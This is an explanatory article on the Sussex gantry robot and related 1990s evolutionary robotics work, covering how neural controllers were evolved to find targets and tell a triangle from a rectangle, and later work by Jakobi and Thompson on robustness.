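# The Sussex gantry robot and unexpected strategies in evolutionary robotics

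## What was the Sussex gantry robot, and how were its controllers evolved?

The Sussex gantry robot was a camera and a rotating mirror that hung from a motor-driven overhead frame and moved around a small arena as if it were a robot on two wheels. Inman Harvey, Phil Husbands and Dave Cliff used it at the University of Sussex in the early 1990s for work in evolutionary robotics, in which researchers breed robot controllers by repeated selection and random change instead of designing them. Each controller was a neural network that turned the robot's sensor signals into motor commands. *Seeing the Light* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1994) described the machine and the first controllers bred on it. These steered towards white paper targets, and one approached a triangle while avoiding a rectangle, using only two small patches of the camera image. As far as the three knew, nobody had evolved visually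 guided behaviour in the real world before.

Writers on AI have since retold results of this kind as early cases of optimisers producing results contrary to their designers' intentions. Whether the gantry robot is such a case depends on which parts of the outcome the researchers decided and which they left to the evolutionary search.

### Why evolve a controller at all?

The group argued that there were limits to what people could design by hand. Most robot builders of the time split the job into perception, planning and action, and worked on each separately. Rodney Brooks at MIT instead added whole behaviours one at a time, each running from sensor to motor, with later layers suppressing or inhibiting earlier ones. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992), in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, expected that approach to become difficult too, because a designer has to foresee how each module will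 interact with the others and with the surroundings. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of modules; going from four modules to ten raises the number of pairs from six to forty-five.

They proposed to specify what the robot should do and leave open how it should do it. This requires a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate's behaviour and so determines which candidates breed. They also wanted the search to work on the smallest available parts, single neurons and the links between them. They objected to Brooks's suggestion of evolving programs in a high-level language because choosing high-level building blocks brings in the designer's prejudices about what a solution looks like. Their argument was a forecast about complicated robots, but a competent engineer could surely have programmed the tasks they actually set, such as heading for a sheet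 of white paper.

Their first robots with vision were simulated. In *Evolving Visually Guided Robots*, Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992) gave a two-wheeled robot six touch sensors and two photoreceptors, simple brightness detectors whose width and direction of view could evolve. The robot lived in an empty cylindrical room with a black wall and a white floor and ceiling. The program calculated each photoreceptor's reading by ray tracing, a graphics technique that follows individual lines of sight into a scene, and averaged the results from sixteen lines. Controllers evolved that used the two brightness readings to stay away from the wall, even when the fitness function did not mention vision.

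Ray-tracing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of objects in the simulated scene, whereas a real camera delivers its image in the same time however cluttered the room. Even with an empty room, Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993), in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, needed about 24 hours on a workstation to take one population of 60 candidates through 100 generations. A simulated scene also contains only the noise, shadow and glare that somebody thought to put in, a problem that faster computers would not have solved. By 1994 Harvey and colleagues considered the plausible modelling of visual input "highly problematic" even with its computational demands set aside.

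### The apparatus

The gantry was a cheap substitute for a whole population of mobile robots, each with its own fast computer and adjustable sensors, which the group could not afford. A horizontal girder ran along two side rails and a platform ran along the girder, so two stepper motors could move the platform to any point in the arena. A cylinder about 150 mm across hung from the platform. At its top, a small monochrome camera pointed straight down at a mirror set at 45 degrees, which reflected a horizontal view up into the lens. A third motor turned the mirror to change the direction the robot "faced", while the camera and its cables stayed still. A plastic disc mounted on a joystick below the mirror registered collisions.

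The controller had no access to these motors. Its outputs set the speeds of two virtual wheels, left (A) and right (B), each a whole number from −2 to 2, and software converted these into movements of the frame and mirror. With φ as the direction the robot faced, the conversion was:

- speed along the X axis, proportional to (A + B) sin φ
- speed along the Y axis, proportional to (A + B) cos φ
- turning speed, proportional to A − B

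Settings of 2 and 2 therefore drove the robot straight ahead, and 2 and −2 spun it on the spot. In principle, a controller evolved this way could have been transferred to a robot with real wheels, but the group never tried it. Their virtual physics was rough, because the robot took about two seconds to reach full speed but could start turning at once.

The system used three computers. The "Brain PC" ran the neural network during a trial and the genetic algorithm between trials. The "Vision PC" handled the camera image. A small single-board computer drove the motors, read the touch sensors and tracked the robot's position. The scoring program used this position, but the controller received input only from the touch sensors and the camera's view through the mirror.

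### From camera image to a single number

A purpose-built circuit captured an image of 64 by 64 pixels fifty times a second, and the system discarded nearly all of each image. The controller received only the average brightness of certain circular patches, called receptive fields, each as a single number. The camera took in about 60 degrees. Each receptive field could be at most about 16 degrees wide, with its centre no more than about 22 degrees from the middle of the view.

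The Vision PC read 25 pixels scattered across each field, averaged them and scaled the result to a whole number from 0 to 15. If a field lay half on white paper and half on dark wall, the number would fall somewhere in the middle and would not show which half was paper. As the robot turned and the paper filled the field, the number would rise, and the Vision PC would send each new value to the Brain PC as a single byte. Real light made the values unsteady, with individual pixels varying by up to 2 units on the same scale even when the robot stood still.

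The hardware allowed up to 256 receptive fields, but the 1994 experiments used three, so the controller received only three four-bit numbers from the camera at any instant. The number, size and position of the fields make up the controller's visual morphology, and the group let size and position evolve together with the network.

### The genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm is a search that repeatedly scores a population of candidates and breeds the next population from the better ones, with random changes. Each candidate is encoded as a genotype, a string of symbols that the program can copy, mutate and recombine. The population on the gantry was 30. The software decoded each genotype into a controller, tested it on the robot and ranked the 30 by score. It then bred the next 30, giving the top-ranked candidate twice the median candidate's chance of being a parent. The chance fell linearly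 with rank, to almost zero for the lowest. Because selection used rank instead of raw score, the top candidate had the same advantage whether the scores were far apart or nearly tied.

Each offspring combined stretches of genotype from two parents, an operation called crossover, and then underwent a few random mutations. The best candidate of each generation also passed unchanged into the next, so it could not be lost.

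Each genotype had two parts, or chromosomes. One was a fixed-length string of bits that gave the position and size of the three receptive fields. The other was a variable-length string of characters that described the network. Each neuron's entry began with a marker, followed by a list of its outgoing links. Each link gave its type and how far to count along the string to find its target. There were always seven input neurons, three for the receptive fields and four for the touch sensors, and four output neurons, two for each virtual wheel. The rest of the network could vary and could include loops. In a later survey, Meyer, Husbands and Harvey (2008), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, noted that most comparable work lacked this freedom of wiring.

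The neurons themselves were simple. Each added up its excitatory inputs, added a random number between −0.1 and 0.1, and passed the total x through a threshold function:

- F(x) = 0 if x is 0 or less
- F(x) = x/2 if x lies between 0 and 2
- F(x) = 1 if x is 2 or more

Inhibition ran through a separate veto channel. When a neuron's summed excitatory input exceeded 0.75, it sent a signal along any veto links, and this signal cut the excitatory output of each receiving neuron to zero, however strong that neuron's own inputs were. For example, a neuron with inputs of 0.6 and 0.4 would have a total input of 1.0, give an output of about 0.5, and silence every neuron it had a veto link to. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands based the veto crudely on inhibition in insect nervous systems.

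All links had the same strength and delay, and nothing in a network changed while the robot ran, so the controllers could not learn. They differed only in where their receptive fields were, how many neurons they had and which neurons were linked to which.

The group set each controller's fitness to its worst score in four trials of about 25 seconds each. In the first task, the robot started every trial in the same corner but faced a different way each time. The group used the worst score because of simulations in 1992, in which Harvey and colleagues had compared robots selected on their average score with robots selected on their worst. Selection on the average gave a better average, but the worst trials were poor and erratic. Selection on the worst trial brought the average and worst scores close together, which is better for a robot that has to work wherever it starts.

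A generation of 30 controllers took about an hour and a half, or 3 minutes per controller, of which four full trials account for 100 seconds. Fifteen generations therefore took about 22 hours and tested 450 controllers. The 1993 simulation had tested some 6,000 candidates in a day, so the gantry was around twelve times slower, a little worse than the factor of under ten that Harvey and colleagues gave. But the gantry used real light, and the researchers could add more objects to the arena without increasing the computing time.

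### A starting population picked by eye

The group first ran evolution twice from random genotypes, the usual starting point, but neither run had made much progress after 15 generations. They then went back to a random population of 30, watched the robot run each controller, and looked for "interesting" behaviour. Two of the 30 moved forwards in a way that changed when the white target came into view. The group chose one of these and filled the whole starting population with copies of it. In two runs from this start, very fit controllers appeared within ten generations.

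Their justification came from Harvey's doctoral work on SAGA. In *Species Adaptation Genetic Algorithms*, Harvey (1992) began with the problem of evolving increasingly complicated machines. The genotypes have to be able to grow, but a large jump in length produces offspring whose fitness is unrelated to the parent's. Genotypes therefore have to grow in small steps, and a population that grows this way will be a species, made up of near-identical relatives. Two members of the same species have a good chance of producing fit offspring, while members of different species have almost none.

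Thirty random genotypes are, in this sense, thirty species with one member each. Two of them may both behave promisingly, but their wiring is unrelated, so crossing them nearly always produces a useless controller. Crossover can only start to help once one lineage has taken over. On this argument, the early generations of a random start do little except determine which lineage takes over, and starting with a population of clones skips that stage. SAGA also suited incremental evolution, the group's practice of evolving a population on an easy task and then continuing with it on harder ones, because every task after the first begins with closely related genotypes.

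There was some evidence that a genetically converged population can keep improving, although users of genetic algorithms often assumed it could not. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1993), in *Genetic Convergence in a Species of Evolved Robot Control Architectures*, followed a simulated population of 60 from a random start. After about 20 generations, its members shared about 95 per cent of their genotype, but their scores were still low. Fitness rose sharply only at around generation 30, and kept improving after that. Harvey later went further, arguing in his undated *FAQ SAGA* that all genetic algorithms converge genetically in this way, typically within the first ten generations.

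The argument explains why starting from clones does little harm, but the choice of which controller to clone was still not neutral. Harvey and colleagues acknowledged that noise dominated the official scores in the first random population, so the scores were of little use for choosing between candidates. Selection by score alone might have let almost any of the 30 take over. The people watching could see which controllers already responded to the target, and by choosing one of those they added information that the fitness function could not supply. Harvey and colleagues said they did this partly to save time and partly to give the search "some desired initial direction", and they described their whole approach as "human-directed evolution".

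It is hard to say how much the choice mattered, because two runs against two are far too few to settle anything, as the researchers pointed out. The failed runs also don't show that a random start could not have worked on the gantry, because they stopped at generation 15, half as many generations as the simulated population had needed before its scores rose sharply. In the 1993 simulations, some random starts succeeded without human help. Of every eight populations, three to five improved only moderately in 100 generations, and the rest came close to the maximum score.

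So the first selection on the gantry, and possibly the most important one, was a human judgement. Harvey, Di Paolo and colleagues (2005), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, later recommended the method as a way to build such systems with "minimal (or controllable) prejudices", and picking the ancestor by hand is a controllable prejudice. It was also a limited one, because the chosen controller could do nothing close to finding the target and driving up to it. That ability evolved in later generations, after people had stopped selecting controllers by eye.

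## How did the evolved controllers find a target and tell a triangle from a rectangle?

The robot's first task was to reach a white wall. Harvey and colleagues put a strip of white paper, 150 cm wide and 22 cm high, along one long side of the dark arena. In each trial the scoring program took 20 readings at fixed intervals and added them up:

E₁ = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y₂₀

Y is the robot's distance from the opposite wall, so a controller scored well by reaching the papered side early and staying there. The formula has no term for the paper or for vision, and the researchers only "hoped" that controllers would use the camera. The way they ran the trials favoured controllers that did. Only the worst of the four differently angled starts counted, so a controller that simply drove forwards would fail by hitting a dark wall. The software did not let a robot slide along a wall it had hit, and a controller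 could not find its way by touch because a software error had switched off the touch sensors.

In the two successful runs, the best controllers turned on the spot until the paper came into view, drove straight at it and stopped on reaching it.

### A narrower target

The group then replaced the strip with a target 22 cm wide, about two-thirds of the way along the same wall and away from the robot's starting corner. Viewed straight on from 1.5 m, the strip would have spanned about 53 degrees, nearly the camera's whole view. The new target would have spanned about 8 degrees, half the width of the largest receptive field the system allowed. The mirror turned in steps of 3.75 degrees, so the target would have been a little over two steps wide.

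The fitness function changed as well:

E₂ = −(d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂₀)

Here d is the robot's distance from the centre of the target. All scores are negative, and the best are those closest to zero.

Evolution continued from the twelfth generation of one of the first runs. The controller that had done best with the wide strip did very poorly with the narrow target, and a different member of the population scored highest at first. One likely reason is that E₁ gave the same score for every point along the papered wall, while E₂ gave higher scores for getting close to one spot.

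Within six generations, a controller evolved that reliably found the narrow target. It also worked under conditions it had not evolved in, when Harvey and colleagues started it from widely varying random positions, moved the target, or used targets that were smaller or had other shapes.

To see whether starting with the wide strip had helped, the group ran evolution again from the same clones, using the narrow target and E₂ throughout. This run produced high-scoring controllers after 15 generations, compared with 18 in total for the run that began with the strip, but its controllers did much worse in the more general tests. The result is consistent with incremental evolution working, but it comes from only one run of each kind. The researchers called it "suggestive" and said they did not have enough data to report anything statistically significant.

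### Following a moving target

The group then tested several of the narrow-target controllers on a task that had not been part of their evolution. The group replaced the paper target with a white cylinder of similar width and pushed it smoothly around the arena, and the best controller followed it.

Harvey and colleagues traced the signals through this controller's network to find out how it worked. Only two of its three receptive fields affected the robot's behavior. When both were dark, a noisy neuron kept a pair of feedback loops going, which turned the robot on the spot. When field 1 was bright, inhibition between the motor signals kept the robot driving straight ahead, whatever field 2 registered. If the target slipped out of field 1, the robot went back to turning until it found the target again.

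That rule alone is enough to follow a moving object, because it uses only the current brightness and needs no record of where the target was. But the pursuit would be jerky, because the robot would stop to spin each time it lost the cylinder. Field 2 made the pursuit smoother. When field 1 was dark and field 2 was moderately bright, the robot moved in a circle of medium radius instead of spinning. When field 2 was very bright, a neuron inhibited itself and the robot went back to turning on the spot. The researchers considered the circling response particularly important for the "surprisingly smooth" tracking.

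The position of field 2 had been useful in the original task because it let the robot exploit other visual features of the arena and fix on the target quickly. Nobody had selected for tracking, and the task did not guarantee it, since several other controllers evolved on the same task failed with the cylinder.

### The triangle and the rectangle

For the last task, the group fixed two pieces of white paper to one wall. One was a rectangle 21 cm wide and 29.5 cm high, and the other was an isosceles triangle with the same base and height. The controller had to approach the triangle but not the rectangle.

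The tracker's rule could not have told the two shapes apart, because white paper in field 1 sent the robot forwards whatever the paper's shape. Measuring the total amount of white would not have worked either. The triangle has half the rectangle's area, but a shape's area in the image shrinks with the square of its distance, so a rectangle 1.4 m away covers about as much of the image as a triangle 1 m away.

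The third fitness function, E₃, again added up 20 readings, each made up of a reward minus a penalty:

- The reward was D₁ − d₁, where D₁ is the triangle's distance from a fixed origin on the gantry and d₁ is its distance from the robot. Once the robot came within a threshold distance of the triangle, the program tripled this reward.
- The penalty applied only within the same threshold distance of the rectangle. The program calculated it from the rectangle's distances from the origin and from the robot, and from the distance between the two targets.

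The targets stood more than twice the threshold distance apart, so the bonus and penalty zones could not overlap. Over most of the floor, the score depended only on the robot's distance from the triangle.

The starting population was the last generation from the incremental run with the narrow target. After about 15 more generations, some controllers approached the triangle and not the rectangle from all four starting positions. In two of these positions, the robot directly faced one of the targets; in the other two, it was midway between them, once facing the wall and once facing away. Counting from the original clones, this took at least 33 generations, or about 50 hours on the gantry.

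This task showed that the visual morphology and the network can evolve together. Harvey and colleagues also concluded, as they had hoped, that it showed the value of evolving them together. But they did not repeat the task with receptive fields fixed in advance, so the result is no evidence that evolving the fields works better.

The fittest controller again used only two of its three fields. The earlier ones had relied on one field at a time, whereas this one depended on the combination:

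| Field 1 | Field 2 | What happened in the network | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A group of four neurons (3, 5, 6 and 11) drove the motors | Rotated |
| High | Low | A link from neuron 0 activated neuron 14 | Rotated |
| Medium high | Medium high | Inputs to neurons 12 and 13 roughly cancelled out; 14 was strongly active | Rotated |
| High | High | Inhibition left only neuron 14 active | Rotated |
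| Low | High | Neurons 12 and 14 were active; 13 was inhibited | Went straight |

The robot drove forwards only when field 2 was bright and field 1 was dark, which required a boundary between white paper and dark wall to fall between the two fields.

The rectangle has such boundaries too, and the robot often fixed on one and started towards it. As the robot got closer, the rectangle grew in the image until it filled both fields. Both signals then went high, and the robot turned away, towards the triangle.

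As the robot approached the triangle, white paper also entered field 1 and made the robot turn, but the turn ended almost at once. Field 1 quickly went dark again while field 2 stayed bright, and the robot carried on, usually only slightly off its original path. Harvey and colleagues attributed this to how the fields were arranged relative to the triangle's geometry.

The dimensions of the paper show how this can work. Each side of the triangle leans about 20 degrees from the vertical, since it moves 10.5 cm sideways over a height of 29.5 cm. The triangle therefore gets narrower towards the top, while the rectangle is equally wide all the way up. Suppose that the robot is half a metre away, with field 1 pointing three-quarters of the way up the paper and field 2 a quarter of the way up:

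| Shape | Width seen by field 1 | Width seen by field 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 5.25 cm (6 degrees) | 15.75 cm (18 degrees) |
| Rectangle | 21 cm (24 degrees) | 21 cm (24 degrees) |

If both fields are small and start in the middle of the triangle, a single 3.75-degree jump of the mirror takes field 1 off the paper and leaves field 2 well inside it, which restores the combination that sends the robot forwards. On the rectangle, the same jump leaves both fields on white paper, so the robot keeps turning. It has to turn about 12 degrees to reach the edge. Both fields then leave the paper together, and having both off the paper also makes the robot turn.

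These positions are only an illustration, and the real fields were probably not exactly one above the other. If they had been, the robot could hardly have fixed on the rectangle's vertical edge.

When the robot reached the triangle, it either stopped or slowly turned away and looped back, depending on its angle of approach.

### Does the controller recognise triangles?

The researchers started this controller from many other positions near the far wall, and it behaved in much the same way each time. This is good evidence that it could tell these two sheets of paper apart, but much weaker evidence that it could recognise triangles in general, because they reported no tests with the two sheets swapped, with a triangle of a different size or with any third shape. Under the rule in the table, a white trapezium with steeply leaning sides might have attracted the robot just as well, while a triangle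 standing on its point might have failed to attract it.

The controller also could not have told the two shapes apart from a single still image. When the robot first fixed on the edge of the rectangle, its two signals had the same pattern as when it was heading for the triangle. The patterns differed only after the robot had driven closer and begun to turn.

Cliff and Noble (1997), in *Knowledge-Based Vision and Simple Visual Machines*, argued that evolved machines of this kind do not use internal representations. They were challenging the common assumption in machine vision that a system sees by building an internal model of the scene and then acting on it. Nobody specifies such a model for an evolved controller, so researchers have to analyze the controller to find out whether it contains one. Cliff and Noble knew of no analysis of such a machine that had found one.

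One simulated robot from the early Sussex work drove to the centre of a round room. Its network had internal states that correlated with being at the centre. But the network stored no record of how the room looked from there, and it didn't decide which way to turn by comparing the current view with a stored one.

They also used a thought experiment adapted from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. A robot with two light sensors and two driven wheels turns towards a light bulb and accelerates into it. Each sensor is wired, through an amplifier, to the motor on the opposite side. The sensor on the brighter side therefore drives the opposite wheel faster, which is enough to turn the robot towards the bulb. Someone who sees only this behaviour might wrongly guess that a circuit compares the two sensor readings and works out a steering command.

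Cliff and Noble's argument depends on what counts as a representation, and for this they drew on an analysis by Inman Harvey. On his view, a claim of representation has four parts: P is used by Q to represent R to S. The letters "mast" represent a ship's pole when one English speaker writes to another, but ointment or fat between speakers of Serbo-Croat. A researcher can say that a high signal in the robot's field 2 represents white paper to the researcher. If the signal represents paper to the robot, some part of the robot has to read it, and one must then explain how that part understands what it reads. Cliff and Noble added that a real representation must be capable of being wrong, and said that misrepresentation was impossible in these machines.

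The triangle controller casts some doubt on that last claim. When the robot headed for the edge of the rectangle, it made an error, and not only by the standards of a person watching. The controller's ancestors had reproduced because this combination of signals usually led them to the triangle, and the fitness function penalised them for ending up near the rectangle. If a history of selection can settle what a signal is for, then "field 2 bright, field 1 dark" was for finding the triangle, and here it led the robot to the wrong shape. Cliff and Noble would presumably answer that the robot itself had no access to this standard. That is true, but having access to the standard is a stricter requirement than being capable of error.

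Cliff and Noble also pointed out that most of the people who had analysed these machines already doubted that representations were useful in explaining behaviour, so they might have had a vested interest in not finding any. There was also no agreed procedure for outsiders to check their conclusions. Cliff and Noble conceded that, until there was one, arguments that representation plays no part in evolved vision were "unsound", and so were arguments that it does.

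Their narrower point is correct for the gantry robot. Harvey and colleagues could explain the triangle controller's behaviour from its wiring, the position of its fields and the way the image changed as the robot moved. This explanation doesn't involve a stored triangle or a comparison with one, which is what most people would mean by recognising a shape. At most, the controller had a signal whose function was to pick out one kind of edge.

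### How little vision does a task need?

Other researchers in the 1990s also evolved robots and simulated agents that used very little sensory information. Cliff and Noble's examples included a small wheeled robot with eight light detectors, which Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada evolved to travel through a maze without hitting the walls. Cliff and Geoffrey Miller evolved simulated predators and prey that chased and fled using at most 14 pixels. Randall Beer evolved the simulated agents most similar to the triangle controller. They had five or seven proximity detectors, and their tasks included telling shapes apart and turning towards objects of a particular shape.

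Cliff and Noble thought that animals often use similar shortcuts. A gannet diving for fish can hit the water at 24 metres per second. It has to fold its wings before impact to avoid injury, but if it folds them too early it can no longer steer. The image of the sea's surface expands as the bird falls, and the pattern of that expansion is enough to give the time left before impact, so the bird doesn't need to work it out from a three-dimensional model of the scene. The triangle controller also depended on how an image grows during an approach, but only to trigger a turn.

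More recently, *What if Eye...?* (2025) evolved eyes and behaviour together in simulated animals that had to navigate, detect objects or track them. The simulation could also change the eye's optics, whereas the gantry's lens was fixed. According to Lund University, whose researchers did the work with colleagues at MIT, the animals began blind, came to react to light over the generations and eventually had eyes.

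The team used the simulations to explore what would have happened if vision had served only one purpose, if lenses had never evolved or if brains had stayed small. Eyes evolved differently depending on the task. Lens-like optics emerged because they let an eye collect enough light while still seeing precisely where it came from. *What if Eye...?* also reported scaling laws linking the sharpness of an animal's vision to the amount of neural processing that supports it, which suggests that how much visual detail is useful depends on the brain as well as the task.

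## Which results had the designers not planned, and what did later Sussex experiments do about them?

Harvey and colleagues wanted small visual systems, and they started with very little vision because they meant to work up from simple cases to complex ones. When the fittest triangle controller used only two receptive fields, they reported it as a success for "extremely minimal vision systems and very small networks". Their design partly explains the small number, since they had allowed only three fields and the search reduced that to two.

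Other results in the same paper did surprise them.

### The broken touch sensors

The researchers discovered only later that the touch sensors had been off, and that the successful controllers had avoided the walls by sight alone. They wrote in a footnote to the paper that this made the first task "far harder than we had intended".

The fault was in the apparatus, and it may have helped, because with working touch sensors a controller might have bumped its way round to the papered side and scored fairly well without using the camera.

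The error also made one of the touch inputs, unit 5, give out a random signal between 0 and 0.25. In the controller that followed the white cylinder, unit 5 was the noisy neuron that kept the robot turning when it saw nothing bright, so the robot used a malfunction to search for its target. Harvey and colleagues called the result a "tightly self-regulating system". Unit 5 was also one of the four neurons that turned the robot in the later triangle controller, which came from the same lineage. Correcting the error would have removed the extra noise, and the group did not report whether either controller could still search without it.

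The robot found the target, as the researchers wanted, but it used a mechanism that none of them would have designed. Here too, the unexpected result did not come from a flaw in the fitness function.

Many controllers in the random starting populations turned jerkily on the spot, which puzzled the designers for a while. The cause was the rough virtual physics, which let brief, erratic signals turn the robot without moving it far. The two thin bolts holding up the lower part of the robot also showed up in the camera image as dark bars whenever the mirror faced them. A controller could in principle have used these bars as a compass, but nobody reported one that did.

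### Daylight and reflections

Controllers that evolved in the daytime worked badly at night under artificial light alone, and vice versa, because the range of training conditions was too narrow. The daylight hardly changed during one controller's test, and a whole generation could easily be tested within a single day or night, so a controller that coped with both kinds of light had no advantage over one that coped only with the light at that moment.

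The group responded by screening the gantry from daylight. That made the experiments repeatable but left the controllers as sensitive to light as before. Harvey and colleagues planned to vary the lighting within each trial instead.

Some of the controllers evolved on the narrow target had a different weakness. They relied heavily on incidental cues, which are features of the training conditions that help a controller score well but are not part of the intended task. The ceiling lights lit the dark walls unevenly, every trial started in the same corner, and the target never moved, so a bright patch of wall was as good a landmark as the paper. When the researchers changed the starting position or brought in the moving cylinder, these controllers tended to chase reflected spots of light on the walls.

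The fitness function measured the right thing, the robot's distance from the real target. But the trials were so similar that controllers relying on the paper target could score as well as those relying on its surroundings. The researchers could tell them apart only by testing them under new conditions after evolution had finished.

### Jakobi's minimal simulations

Nick Jakobi, a doctoral student at Sussex, worked on the lighting problem. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) reports that the triangle controllers evolved on the gantry were about 80 per cent reliable, and only under certain lighting. They failed if somebody opened the blinds during the day or had the wrong overhead lights on. The group then hung lamps above the gantry that switched on and off at different frequencies, known at Sussex as the "disco lights". The old controllers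 failed completely under these lamps, and by 1997 nobody had managed to evolve a replacement on the real machine.

Jakobi went back to simulation, which the group had left because it could not model vision realistically. He argued that a simulation has to be right only about the features a controller uses, so the designer picks a small set of features that are enough for the task and models those. The program changes all other features of the simulation at random from one trial to the next. A controller that relies on those other features will do well in some trials and badly in others, so it will lose out to one that ignores them. The program also varies the modelled features slightly, because the model will never be exact. Jakobi called the result a minimal simulation.

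The changes have to come between trials. A controller can depend on noise that is present in every trial, as the cylinder-following controller depended on unit 5. In earlier work with Husbands and Harvey, Jakobi had run simulations with more noise than a real robot has. Controllers evolved that used the extra noise, and they failed on the real robot.

He first tried the method on a Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. It had to drive down a corridor, detect which side a light shone from, and turn to that side at a T-junction. The simulation contained no junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program moved it into the middle of a second one, facing the wall. This left an unbroken wall behind the robot where the real maze had an opening, so the program made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and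 random in the rest. The evolved controller turned the real robot the correct way in all 60 trials.

For the gantry, Jakobi simulated a white triangle and a white near-square, each 20 cm wide and 22.5 cm high, on the black wall of an arena. Each visual input was now a single pixel of the camera image, and its position could evolve. The program worked out where each pixel pointed and gave it a value on the camera's scale of 0 to 15:

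- between 14 and 15 if it pointed at either white shape
- between 0 and 13 if it pointed at a black wall
- anything from 0 to 15 if it pointed at the floor or ceiling

In some trials the values varied over time within these ranges, in some they varied as the robot turned, and in others they stayed constant. A controller could therefore rely on paper being brighter than wall, but not on any particular pattern of light. The program also shifted the angle of the view, moved the corners of the shapes by up to 5 cm and varied the robot's momentum, because the real robot's mirror was warped and its drive belts were loose.

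Each controller's score was its average over eight trials, four with the triangle on the left and four with it on the right. Because the shapes swapped sides, these trials, unlike the 1994 tests, ruled out controllers that always headed for the same side.

The type of network used in 1994 repeatedly failed in this simulation, and Jakobi replaced it with one that had adjustable connection strengths. Evolving a successful controller took nearly 6,000 generations of 100 candidates, which took about 12 hours on a workstation and would have taken more than three years on the gantry.

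He then tested it on the real gantry with the disco lights on:

| Position of triangle | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 98 of 100 | One while Jakobi was blocking the lights as he polished the rails, one unexplained |
| Left | 97 of 100 | Three in which the robot missed the triangle on its first turn and ran out of time |

The improvement on 80 per cent is large, particularly as the lighting was much harder. But Jakobi had changed the network, the visual inputs, the amount of searching and the training conditions, so this experiment alone does not show which changes mattered.

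Jakobi, Husbands and Smith (1998), in *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error*, repeated the task with four types of network, including the 1994 type. This time the 1994 type succeeded, after 6,000 generations or more, so the choice of network cannot explain the whole improvement. The remaining explanations are the varied training and the much longer search, which are hard to separate because only a fast simulation made such a long search possible.

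The same experiments produced more than 50 controllers that reached the triangle in at least 30 successive trials on the real gantry under the flashing lights. All of them used one or both of two related strategies. In one, the robot turned until one pixel was bright and another was darker. The pixels were placed so that this happened reliably only when the robot faced the triangle. The other strategy used two pixels, one above the other. As the robot turned towards the triangle, the lower pixel became bright clearly before the upper one, because the triangle is wider at the bottom. There was no such delay when the robot turned towards the rectangle.

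The 1994 controller had worked in much the same way as the first strategy. Such a tiny visual system could therefore evolve in more than one run and in more than one kind of network, and it could be made robust.

A drawback of minimal simulations is that the designer has to decide beforehand what a controller may rely on. The Sussex group had turned to evolution partly to keep such decisions out of the search. Jakobi acknowledged that his method ruled out solutions based on features nobody had thought of. He cited the work of his Sussex colleague Adrian Thompson as a "beautiful example" of what evolution could do without that restriction.

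### Thompson's tone circuit

Thompson evolved electronic circuits directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose many small logic cells can be rewired by loading a new configuration into its memory. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), he described a circuit that had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

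Telling the two tones apart would have been easy with a clock, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. The circuit could use only a 10-by-10 corner of the array, where each cell responded within a few nanoseconds. One tone repeated every millisecond and the other every tenth of a millisecond, so the cells were roughly 100,000 times too fast for the job, and many people thought it could not be done.

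Each genotype was a string of 1,800 bits that set the function and connections of the 100 cells. For each of the 50 candidates in a generation, the computer configured the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was:

fitness = |k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀| / 10

S₁ is the total for the five 1 kHz bursts, and S₁₀ is the total for the five 10 kHz bursts. Thompson first set the constants k₁ and k₂ both to 1, but tiny differences in the measurements then rewarded circuits that merely copied their input to their output, and the search got stuck on them. He corrected this fault in the fitness function by choosing almost equal constants that gave such circuits a score of zero.

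The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input. Around generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer, because the cells were no longer acting as on-off logic. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson continued the run to generation 5,000, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

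To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed cells at constant values one at a time and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells that he could not fix without making the circuit worse. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing one of them severely damaged performance. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

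Unlike the noise from unit 5, this was the kind of result Thompson had been looking for. He had not predicted the particular mechanism, but he had designed the experiment to let a circuit use any physical property of the silicon, including those that engineers normally design around.

The circuit, however, depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. During evolution, the chip's case had stayed within about 5°C of 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones began to flicker briefly to the wrong voltage. He thought that "no more could reasonably be expected of it", since nothing had selected for a wider range.

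He also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent, but another member of the population was within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

Thompson proposed a remedy like Jakobi's, but with real rather than simulated variation. He planned to score each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. He later called this controlled environment the "Evolvatron".

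Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter recount in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021) that the manufacturer discontinued the main chip used in this line of work, and makers of later chips stopped publishing the format of their configuration files. Whitley and colleagues revived the approach on a newer chip whose format other people had reverse-engineered. When they loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of one model, its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz. A circuit that relies on exact timing on one of these chips could easily malfunction on another.

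### Robots controlled by transistors

In 2020 a Sussex team that included Garvie, Flascher, Thompson and Husbands combined the two lines of work in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*. They evolved circuits on an array of 256 configurable transistors to steer a small wheeled robot. They used a poor camera, with washed-out colours and a delay of 0.6 seconds, to test whether such circuits could cope with bad data. As on the gantry, the visual inputs evolved along with the controller. Each of the five inputs compared the brightness or redness of neighbouring rectangles in the image.

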